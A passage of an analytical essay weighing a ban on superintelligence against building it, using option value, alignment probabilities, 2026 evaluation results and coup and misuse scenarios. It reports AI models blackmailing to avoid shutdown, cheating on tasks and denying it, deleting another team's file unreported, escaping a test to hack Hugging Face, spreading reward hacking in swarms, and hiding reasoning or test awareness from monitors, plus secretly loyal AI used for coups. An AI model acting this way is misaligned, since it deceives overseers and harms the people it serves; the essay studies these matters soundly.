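Clearing the forest now is worth 20 + 60 = 80. Preserving it forever is worth 10 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 65. If these are the only choices, people should clear it. But they could also preserve the forest for one period, find out whether it contains the drug and then decide. They would keep the forest if it does and clear it if it does not, which is worth

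10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 90.

This is the best of the three, but someone who forgot that people would learn anything would miss it. That person would compare the forest's average second-period value of 55 with the farm's 60, value waiting at 10 + 60 = 70, and clear the forest at once.

The 20 points between 70 and 90 are the option value. In general, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of two later choices and E stands for the expected value, the option value is

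E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term is what people expect to get if they choose after learning the values, and the second is what they expect to get if they choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because people who have learned more can still make the choice they would have made beforehand.

Preserving the forest forever is worth 25 less than waiting, although people do the same thing in the first period either way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that anyone who waits can still decide to preserve the forest later, so committing to it now only takes away a choice.

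A permanent ban on superintelligence has the same disadvantage. In the earlier example, waiting and never building superintelligence involve the same forty years of tools and the same risk of disaster, so the difference of 27 between them is entirely due to the ban being permanent. The difference would grow if research could show in advance which attempts would fail, because people would keep to tools in those cases and the value of waiting would rise from 63 to 68.4.

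Fisher stresses that an option has value only if people learn something by waiting and are still free to act on it. A ban that also stopped alignment research would therefore preserve much less of that value, as would a treaty that let any member veto changes. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD's example is global warming, which may get worse while governments wait for better science. If superintelligence is delayed, people it might have saved will die in the meantime.

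There is also a case for making a ban hard to reverse. Scher and colleagues would let the world keep its AI chips under supervision, partly to preserve useful applications. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If the members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give others time to react, but it would also slow a careful attempt. Someone who expects reckless governments to make the first attempt might reasonably accept that delay.

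### A realistic world without superintelligence

The tool-only baseline is the expected value of a world that keeps to tools. It needs to be described in as much detail as the attempt, starting with whether the ban would hold.

If only one country stops, others may carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if the United States and China both stopped, without global enforcement the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Gan's illustrative scenario gives a longer time for the first case, twelve months. A rival that starts six months behind makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less left to learn. On either estimate, a ban in the United States alone, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, would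 not produce a world with only tools. Somebody else might take over the attempt, perhaps with less concern for safety.

An international ban would be stronger, but its members could cheat. Roussel and colleagues find that states have reason to stop if they think losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning the race. In some of their cases, the leader wants to stop but a weaker rival keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. They think the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited today, though improving.

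Cheating may also become easier over time. Gan assumes that the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so the time a secret project needs to catch up with the paused leader falls from twelve months to less than six after two years. In his main example, the two countries can sustain a voluntary agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means they cannot sustain an agreement. These figures depend heavily on his assumptions, and an agreement that also limited chip production would presumably last longer.

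Limiting chips would not be enough, because algorithms improve too. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need almost 60,000 times less after ten years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, and inspectors would have to check what scientists were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to do this, including methods for finding secret projects, but some of them still need to be developed.

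An estimate can include the chance that a ban fails. In the earlier example, a world that keeps to tools is worth 36 and racing now is worth 25. Suppose a secret project would be worth only 15, because its developers could not ask outsiders for help with safety. If the ban has a 30% chance of failing in this way, its expected value is 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 15 = 29.7. Its advantage over racing falls from 11 to 4.7, and the ban is worse than racing if the chance of failure is above about 52%. A temporary ban could fail in the same way, so the value of waiting needs a similar deduction.

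Better enforcement reduces this risk but creates another. Barnett fears that a long pause would need intrusive surveillance everywhere, because training an advanced AI would eventually become cheap enough for small groups. He calculates that even if a ban made computer hardware about ten times more expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. He also worries that the distrust and corruption from such a system would outlast the pause. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their proposed agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Even if they are right, the baseline should still include the danger of abuse.

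Tools bring their own dangers. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists help with making weapons, fraud by machines that impersonate people, lost jobs and personalised manipulation. He thinks people could probably manage these dangers, at least while tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The strongest systems of late 2026 are well beyond that level, so his view does not necessarily apply to a baseline that includes them.

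A ban would not make existing AI safe either. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use a model of a given strength. A pause stops only the danger from training. The second danger lasts as long as people use the model, although safety research can reduce it.

A world with only tools would also change. Medicine would advance, improving the baseline. Other technologies would become more powerful too, and Bostrom expects the risk of extinction from them to grow. In Binder's model, if the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level, a civilisation that never builds superintelligence will eventually die out, so even a very dangerous attempt is worth making at some point. At a constant 0.1% a year, such a civilisation would last a thousand years on average. But the model gives no weight to the lives people would lead in those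 thousand years, and its conclusion no longer follows if people find other ways to keep reducing the risk.

### Whether the useful tools are also safe

Whoever sets the baseline also has to decide which tools it includes. Barnett believes we can't keep the benefits of advanced AI without the danger. He thinks people worry about general AI agents precisely because such agents would be the most useful for speeding up technological progress. "The two things are intrinsically linked," he writes in a comment under his essay.

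Barnett was answering Guy Raveh, who had suggested speeding up beneficial tools while slowing down large language models. Raveh pointed out that most of AI's scientific advances so far seemed to come from systems built for biology, like AlphaFold, not from the language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that medical progress needs much more than discoveries. He argued that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI machines, because those machines also depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He expects AI agents that can replace workers in many jobs to do far more for health than AlphaFold.

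Barnett's example shows that narrow scientific tools may bring slower progress than their supporters hope. But it does not show that progress needs general AI agents, since people built the helium plants themselves. Aguirre could still be right that scientists with good tools could do the work. He also thinks people could combine several AI systems with ordinary software into a general, highly capable system that they could still understand and control. If that works, usefulness and danger are less closely linked than Barnett believes. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would be as useful as an agent that acts on its own.

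The estimator does not have to settle this argument, but does have to assume the same AI tools when counting the baseline's risks as when counting its benefits. If the baseline allows only narrow systems like AlphaFold, the estimate should count their low risk and their more modest benefits. If it includes powerful general assistants, the estimate should also count their dangers and the possibility that someone will turn them into something more autonomous.

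### Risks that both options share

Some dangers would exist whether or not anyone tried to build superintelligence. An asteroid is just as likely to hit the Earth in the next forty years either way. Such a risk doesn't affect which option is better, but it can distort the result if an analyst counts it for only one option.

The earlier example includes a 10% chance of disaster whether superintelligence is attempted later or never built, and the loss from never building it is 63 − 36 = 27. Omitting the disaster only from the tools-only world would raise that world's value to 40 and reduce the estimated loss to 23. Omitting it only from the later attempt would give 70 − 36 = 34. Omitting it from both gives 70 − 40 = 30, which is closer to the correct figure than either. A shared risk of total destruction reduces both values by the same proportion, so it can shrink the difference between them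 but cannot reverse it. A shared harm of a fixed size, such as job losses caused by tools in both worlds, cancels exactly.

Many risks, such as an attack with AI-designed weapons, exist under both options but are larger under one, and only the difference counts. Either option could carry the larger risk. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend people against new biological weapons. If so, the risk is larger without it, and the difference counts against keeping to tools.

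The same rule applies to the daily deaths that Bostrom counts against forgoing superintelligence. People would also keep dying at today's rate during an attempt, until the superintelligence existed, worked as intended and had developed treatments that reached patients. Only the deaths it would prevent after that point count as a loss from forgoing it, weighted by the chance that the attempt gets that far.

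## Estimating whether alignment can be solved, and solved in time

A superintelligence probably has to be aligned to bring the benefits people hope for. Alignment isn't enough by itself, because the people in charge could order an obedient superintelligence to do harm. Several things have to go right to get an aligned superintelligence, and it helps to estimate the chance of each separately.

### Three probabilities

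- ***s*** is the probability that alignment is solvable, meaning that some method people could find and use would make a superintelligence aligned.
- ***q*(*T*)** is the probability that people have found such a method by date *T*, if one exists.
- ***u*** is the probability that whoever builds the superintelligence uses the method, if people have found it.

The chance that an attempt at date *T* produces an aligned superintelligence is

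*s* × *q*(*T*) × *u*.

Suppose *s* is 0.7, *q* is 0.6 and *u* is 0.9. These invented figures each look fairly hopeful, but their product is only 0.378. If ordinary training is enough, as some optimists expect, people already have a method, even if nobody can prove it works, and *q* is close to 1 today.

Delay can raise *q* by giving researchers more time, and it may raise *u* by easing the pressure of a race. It cannot raise *s*, because research can only help people find out whether a usable method exists, not change whether one does. The chance of success therefore never exceeds *s*, however long people wait.

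This is why a single figure for the chance of success can mislead. Two forecasters could both put it at 9%, assuming that the builder will use any method available, but for different reasons. One thinks alignment is almost certainly solvable but that researchers need much more time (*s* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1). The other thinks it is probably impossible, but that if a method exists, researchers have almost certainly found it (*s* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9). A long delay could raise the first forecaster's figure to nearly 90%, but could never raise the second's above 10%.

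If *s* is zero, every attempt fails, no matter when people make it. In the earlier example, the best feasible future was worth 100, the end of civilisation 0 and a world that keeps to tools 36. An attempt that always ends civilisation is worth 0, so people who forgo it lose nothing and gain 36. Waiting forty years and then trying would only postpone the disaster. A failed superintelligence might do less damage than ending civilisation, but people would still lose nothing by forgoing it as long as they were better off with tools.

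The ceiling matters even when *s* is above zero. On the same scale, assuming an aligned superintelligence would certainly lead to the best feasible future, an attempt must have more than a 36% chance of success to be worth more than keeping to tools. Someone who puts *s* at 0.3 can therefore reject the attempt without estimating *q* or *u*.

### Arguments that alignment is impossible

Some writers think *s* is zero or close to it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI control, complained in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control an AI with general human abilities. He wants researchers to find out whether the problem can be solved before they invest heavily in it. That seems sensible, since people wasted centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines. But the lack of a proof is only weak evidence of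 impossibility. The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane without first proving that they could. Yampolskiy's complaint is a reason to keep *s* below 1, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far below.

Forrest Landry has a more direct argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, about machinery that can maintain itself without people. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep making new ones, and some will differ slightly from the old. Variants that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or spread will become more common. Computer hardware and the factories that make it need very different conditions from those people need. The machinery cannot detect every side effect of its parts, because its monitors are parts too and have side effects of their own. Landry concludes that the planet would gradually come to suit hardware and become deadly to people,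 probably within 500 years.

This argument uses a demanding definition of alignment, which requires a self-sufficient system to stay safe for centuries. Even under that definition, it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. Nobody can track every molecule in a building, but a thermostat keeps the building comfortable, because people only need certain conditions to stay within limits. Landry's supporters answer that temperature is unusually easy to measure, and that people depend on countless other conditions. They may be right, but to prove impossibility they would have to show that people need more control than a superintelligence could achieve, and they haven't measured either amount. The argument also doesn't apply to a superintelligence that relies on people for its chips and electricity.

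Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that safe tests can't show which rule an AI has learned. It might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity and then lie. Both rules fit everything researchers could observe before the AI gains power, and they can't safely give it that power as a test. He thinks looking inside the AI doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can still study it only in a tiny share of the situations it might meet.

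A small experiment from 2022 shows that the problem is real. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the arguments for and against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end worked equally well. When the researchers later moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

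Arvan's argument shows that a misaligned system could pass any given set of tests, but not that the systems people train will be like that. By the same reasoning, no inspection could show that a bridge will stand next year, because "strong" and "strong until next year" fit the same measurements. Engineers trust the bridge because they understand what holds it up and know of nothing that would make it fail then. Arvan could reply that a bridge doesn't hide its faults from inspectors, whereas an AI with hidden goals might. This is a good reason to give tests less weight, but they are still evidence if misaligned systems sometimes fail them. A superintelligence could also be aligned even if nobody could prove it, so his argument lowers confidence in any particular method more than it lowers *s*.

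*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at a proof. It gives five mathematical arguments about "policies", the rules by which AI systems turn inputs into outputs. A policy is perfectly safe only if no possible input leads to a harmful output, which is a much stricter standard than reliably doing what its operators intend.

One of the five is about checking whether a policy is safe. A single harmful output proves that a policy is unsafe, but to prove that it is safe, a checker may have to rule out every case. A policy with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10<sup>30</sup> cases, and a computer that tried 10<sup>18</sup> of them each second would need 40,000 years. Yao proves that the general problem is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem in that class quickly.

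That still allows for methods that work on some policies. If a policy ignores 95 of its 100 inputs, only 32 cases remain to check. Similarly, no method can tell for every computer program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can easily prove that a loop counting down from ten will. People who wanted to check a superintelligence would look for a design that made checking easy before building it. Nobody knows how to do this for such a capable system, or whether it would limit the system's abilities too much. But a result about the hardest cases cannot rule it out, and Yao accepts that systems "safe by construction" are a possible way forward.

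Yao also says that the result still holds if people tolerate a small error rate. However, the theorem covers only tolerances below the lowest error rate an imperfect policy could have, so it still allows no errors. Another reason Yao gives for focusing on the worst case is that a powerful misaligned AI would search for the rare situations in which it could do harm. This is a good reason not to rely on average behaviour when the AI may be misaligned, but it assumes misalignment, which a proof of impossibility would have to establish.

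The geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that a tiny change in a neural network's settings can make a safe policy unsafe, so safe policies take up no volume in the space of possible settings and training will never find one. This is true at the border between safe and unsafe policies, but a policy with some margin of safety can survive a small enough change. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%. Developers also don't pick settings at random, so training could find safe policies even if they are rare.

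The other three arguments concern learning, storage and training:

- **Learning.** To learn from experience about a one-in-a-million disaster, an AI would need millions of examples. But pilots practise for engine fires in simulators.
- **Storage.** Yao claims that the rules of safe behaviour contain more information than a network can hold. But an AI can look up a law, or ask someone, without having memorised every statute.
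- **Training.** Yao claims that making an AI more capable generally makes it less safe. This is a claim about a tendency, which developers may be able to counteract, and the most capable models of late 2026 are among those that cheat least in one set of tests described below.

Together these arguments make a perfect guarantee look unlikely, which is a reason not to set *s* at 1. But they do not show that *s* is near zero if the goal is a superintelligence that reliably does what its operators intend.

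### The case that people can solve it

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, but according to *IABIED Book Review*, they believe that engineers could in theory make an AI share human values. They have compared the task to landing a rocket on the moon, in that it is possible but requires precision that today's AI developers lack. In the terms used here, they think *s* is high and *q* is tiny for any attempt made soon. This is why they want a long delay rather than a world without superintelligence.

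A critic of their book thinks the odds are better even without a long delay. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that people align an AI about as capable as themselves, which then aligns a slightly stronger successor, and so on. No person or AI would have to align something vastly more intelligent than itself. Developers could also run many fast copies of the first system. For example, 10,000 copies working at ten times human speed would do 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months.

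The first AI does not have to be trustworthy in every situation. Suppose it reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. Developers could ask it to build a system that reliably follows instructions on two-year tasks, as long as building that system would take an expert no more than a year. A weaker AI could supervise a stronger one by having many copies of itself grade the stronger AI's work, or by asking it questions whose answers the weaker AI already has, such as forecasts of events that have since happened.

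Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI good enough to solve alignment would already be too intelligent to trust. Commenters on the essay similarly object that the plan assumes a solution at the first step. They also point out that training is only as good as the people or programs that grade the results. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI could likewise learn to write a plan for aligning its successor that only looks sound, and such a plan would be much harder to grade.

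A longer chain also has more chances to fail. If each AI had a 99% chance of aligning its successor, the chance that all twenty steps succeed would be 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%. At 95% a step, it would be 36%. The critic hopes that each generation will be better at alignment than the last, which would make the later steps safer. But a hidden flaw could pass from one generation to the next. The plan makes it plausible that *s* is well above zero, but it doesn't show that developers can take the first step.

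Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, starts from a similar point and proposes a four-step plan. It begins with an AI that follows instructions on "safe inputs", where it has no real chance of getting away with going rogue. The goal is for it to behave just as well when it does have that chance. Arvan thinks nobody can verify this in advance, but Carlsmith treats it as a scientific problem about how training in some situations affects behaviour in others.

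In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett expects AI to become safer through widespread use, as aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia did, because people see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks language models are improving in this way, and that halting development would mostly interrupt the process. If he is right, *q* depends more on how much experience people have had with AI than on the date.

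Barnett's examples all involve accidents that left other people alive to learn from them. Yao notes that commercial aviation needed a century of fatal crashes to become as safe as it is. People can learn from failures of today's AI in the same way, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave no one alive to learn from it. The commenter titotal adds that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly. Barnett's account therefore supports gradual deployment better than acceleration. It also implies that people who build only AI tools can keep learning, though only about the kinds of AI they allow.

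### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Some of the most encouraging results come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), an Anthropic study of how to stop the company's AI model, Claude, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

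Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. These worked as well as the best of the earlier methods with about one twenty-eighth of the training text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles for it. In separate experiments, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

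The advice result is the most relevant to superintelligence because it shows good behaviour carrying over from one kind of situation to a very different one. Any method for aligning a superintelligence will probably need to do this. But these models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved. They add that their tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

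Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less encouraging in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success with advice may therefore be hard to repeat. Developers also often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, more capable systems will be harder to check just when mistakes become more dangerous.

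Security company Gray Swan began publishing regular comparisons of AI models in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and testers run each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

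| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top show that a very capable model need not cheat often. The differences between companies also bear on *u*. Gray Swan dates its reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon a day apart, yet Neon cheated ten times as often. Google either did not know how to do what OpenAI did to achieve its low rate, or did not do it as well. The same could happen with a method for aligning superintelligence, especially if the company that found it kept it secret.

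Other tests are less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. InternetUA reported that in the same month a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers.

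Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat often when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This matters because superintelligence may consist of many systems working together, as in Aguirre's illustration.

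In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The results from 2026 fit that view. They are good evidence that developers can improve the behaviour of systems people can still correct, but much weaker evidence about systems people could not stop.

### How much time researchers have

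The value of *q*(*T*) depends heavily on *T*. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, an attempt without a delay might leave alignment researchers only a year or two.

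Developers may be able to do more alignment work than the calendar time suggests, because the same AI could help. But some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If the AI worked at ten times human speed, three months would allow only two and a half years' worth of this sequential work, however many copies developers ran. An estimate of *q* should therefore account for how much of the work can be done in parallel and whether developers can trust the AI doing it.

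### What experts' probabilities measure

Experts rarely estimate *s*, *q* or *u*. They usually estimate the probability that AI will lead to a disaster, and they do not all mean the same disaster.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as his critic reports | Will AI take over? | More than 98% |
| The critic | What chance of a takeover do the book's arguments allow? | Anywhere from 10% to 90% |
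| Geoffrey Hinton | Will AI wipe out humanity within 20 years? | 10% |
| AI Futures Project's example | Will development at full speed end in catastrophe? | 75% |
| Barnett | Will AI directly cause human extinction? | "Very low" |

These answers don't directly give the chance of alignment, because an AI could take over without killing everyone, and people could use an aligned AI to cause a catastrophe. Some forecasts also include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, so they understate the risk of building one. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of an AI takeover by 2050 and a 60% chance that people will build a superintelligence by then. If only a superintelligence could take over, the chance of a takeover by 2050, given that people build one by then, is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

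### Updating the estimate

An estimate should change as people learn more. Suppose *s* is 0.7 and *q*(*T*) is 0.6, and date *T* arrives without a solution. Imagine 100 equally likely cases. Alignment is solvable in 70 of them, and researchers have found a method by date *T* in 42 of those. They have failed in the other 28, and in the 30 cases where alignment is impossible. People now know that they are in one of these 58 cases, so the chance that alignment is solvable has fallen to

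0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48.

If researchers then have another period with the same 60% chance of finding a method if one exists, their chance of success is 0.48 × 0.6 = 29%, compared with 42% the first time. A second failure would lower *s* to 0.27. Each extension of a pause is therefore worth less than the last, unless something has improved the research. How much people should learn from a failure depends on how hard they tried. If *q* had been only 0.1, because few people were working on the problem, failure would lower *s* from 0.7 to 0.68.

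The other update concerns a finished system. Suppose the chance that it is aligned is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, with a builder who is certain to use any available method. Developers have a test that 95% of aligned systems pass, as do 30% of misaligned ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to

0.42 × 0.95 / (0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.30) = 0.399 / 0.573 = 0.70.

There is still a 30% chance that the system is misaligned. If it fails, the chance that it is aligned drops to about 5%, which is a strong reason to stop.

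The 30% pass rate for misaligned systems is the hardest figure to justify, because a superintelligence might recognise the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which found signs inside the model that it was sometimes treating a situation as a test without saying so. Developers can also spoil a test through training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on dilemmas similar to the test improved its score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. If 90% of misaligned systems could pass, a pass would raise the chance of alignment only from 42% to 43%. At 95%, aligned and misaligned systems would pass equally often, so developers would learn nothing from the result.

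## Misuse and concentrated power when alignment succeeds

Even an aligned superintelligence brings a good result only if the people it obeys want one. In Aguirre's examples, a crime syndicate would get the same obedience from its AI as a hospital would. Anyone who multiplies the chance of alignment by the value of the best feasible future is assuming that people with good aims will always control the superintelligence.

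### What could follow from an obedient superintelligence

An estimate can divide the cases in which alignment succeeds into three outcomes. Broad benefit means people in general share the gains and no small group rules them. Power concentration means a small group uses its obedient AI to gain lasting control over society. Catastrophic misuse means somebody deliberately uses obedient AI to do harm from which civilisation does not recover. These can overlap, since a dictator might start a war that destroys civilisation, so each case should be counted under its final outcome.

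The earlier invented example gave a 0.378 chance that an attempt produces an aligned superintelligence. Suppose that 60% of those cases lead to broad benefit, 25% to power concentration and 15% to catastrophic misuse. The chance of broad benefit is then 0.378 × 0.6, or about 23%.

The risk of misuse also raises the chance of alignment needed to justify trying to build superintelligence. If every aligned superintelligence led to the best feasible future, an attempt would be worth more than keeping to tools when the chance of alignment was above 36%. If only 60% did, and the other outcomes were as bad as the end of civilisation, the threshold would be 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%. It would be somewhat lower for someone who thinks life under a lasting autocracy is better than extinction.

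These percentages are made up because nobody seems to have published real ones. Forecasts of disaster from AI rarely cover what people would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them.

### How a few people could take control of a country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think that once AI is more capable than people at most kinds of work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, does not give a probability for this.

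Their argument starts from the premise that coups are hard today because rulers need other people. Soldiers must fight, officials must carry out orders and workers must keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to take over in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove the need for soldiers' cooperation by replacing them. A government would have ordinary reasons to do this, since automated forces might cost less, react faster and keep its own soldiers out of danger. Suppose it replaces a tenth of its army each year and makes every new system answer to the head of state. No single step looks like a coup, but after ten years a head of state who ignores an election result no longer has to persuade any soldiers. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because the systems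 work as the head of state intends.

People outside government could also seize power. Those who run an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. The systems would behave normally in tests, then turn on the government after the army had bought them. Such a system is aligned with its designers but not with its operators. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a small number of disloyal machines might be enough. AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so it could also pass the loyalty on. Tests might not reveal this loyalty, just as they might not reveal the hidden goals that worry Arvan.

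The report's third mechanism is exclusive access. If one project gets far ahead, a few of its leaders might be the only people with access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run many copies at once, which would be like having a huge staff of experts whom nobody else could hire. Their lead could grow if the AI speeds up AI research. They might not need an army at first, because they could use their advantage to gain money, influence and control of other systems until they could seize full power.

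These mechanisms can reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to hide loyalties in other AI systems too well for any auditor to detect. If a government then used those systems to automate its army, the army could be loyal to the executive.

Each route could still fail at some step. An army might keep people in charge of its weapons for decades. A company's staff might notice an unusual training run and report it. The leading project might have a rival with AI nearly as good as its own, and that rival could expose a plot or help resist it. The likelihood of such failures depends on the speed of the transition. Armies and legislatures would have time to react to a slow transition, but perhaps not to one that took a year.

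### Why such a regime might last

A short dictatorship would be terrible for the people living under it, but much less of the future would be lost than under one that lasted for centuries. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the ruler's allies change sides, the population rebels or another country defeats them. Obedient AI would weaken most of these causes. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't change sides. AI could read every message in a country, which no human secret police has had the staff to do. Strikes would lose their force if AI did the work. A ruler might live much longer with medicine developed by superintelligence, or leave instructions that the machines kept following after the ruler's death.

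Foreign rivals are harder to remove, because a regime without a monopoly on superintelligence would still face other countries with similar AI. So the most lasting concentration of power probably requires control of the whole world or an agreement among a few rulers. Members of a ruling group could also quarrel or choose to share power. An estimate should therefore multiply the chance that a small group takes control by the chance that it then keeps control. Lasting concentration occurs in 24% of the cases where alignment succeeds if the first chance is 40% and the second is 60%.

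### Misuse by people whose AI obeys them

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people focus too much on whether a superintelligence would escape human control. He thinks the danger lies in the power it confers, regardless of who directs it. In his main example, a doomsday cult member asks a superintelligence to design a fast-spreading, highly lethal virus and help release it, and a system that reliably did what its user wanted would comply.

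Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian quoted by Nielsen, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence that such groups have mostly lacked.

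Nielsen doubts that training a superintelligence to refuse harmful requests would prevent misuse for long, though he accepts that such training has worked to some extent for current chatbots. Armed forces will want systems without such limits, and so will people who believe AI should tell the truth about everything. Developers can use the same techniques to make a safe model or an unsafe one. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove from a model that anyone can download. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one such model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic agent.

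All this matters most if there is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin" to discover, a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up because of the danger, so researchers can sometimes stop in time.

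The chance of catastrophic misuse is therefore the chance that such a recipe exists, multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and uses it before others can defend against it. Invented figures of 30% and 50%, for example, would give 15%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the first chance before finding a recipe. If no such recipe exists, people could still do enormous harm with a superintelligence, but civilisation would be much more likely to recover.

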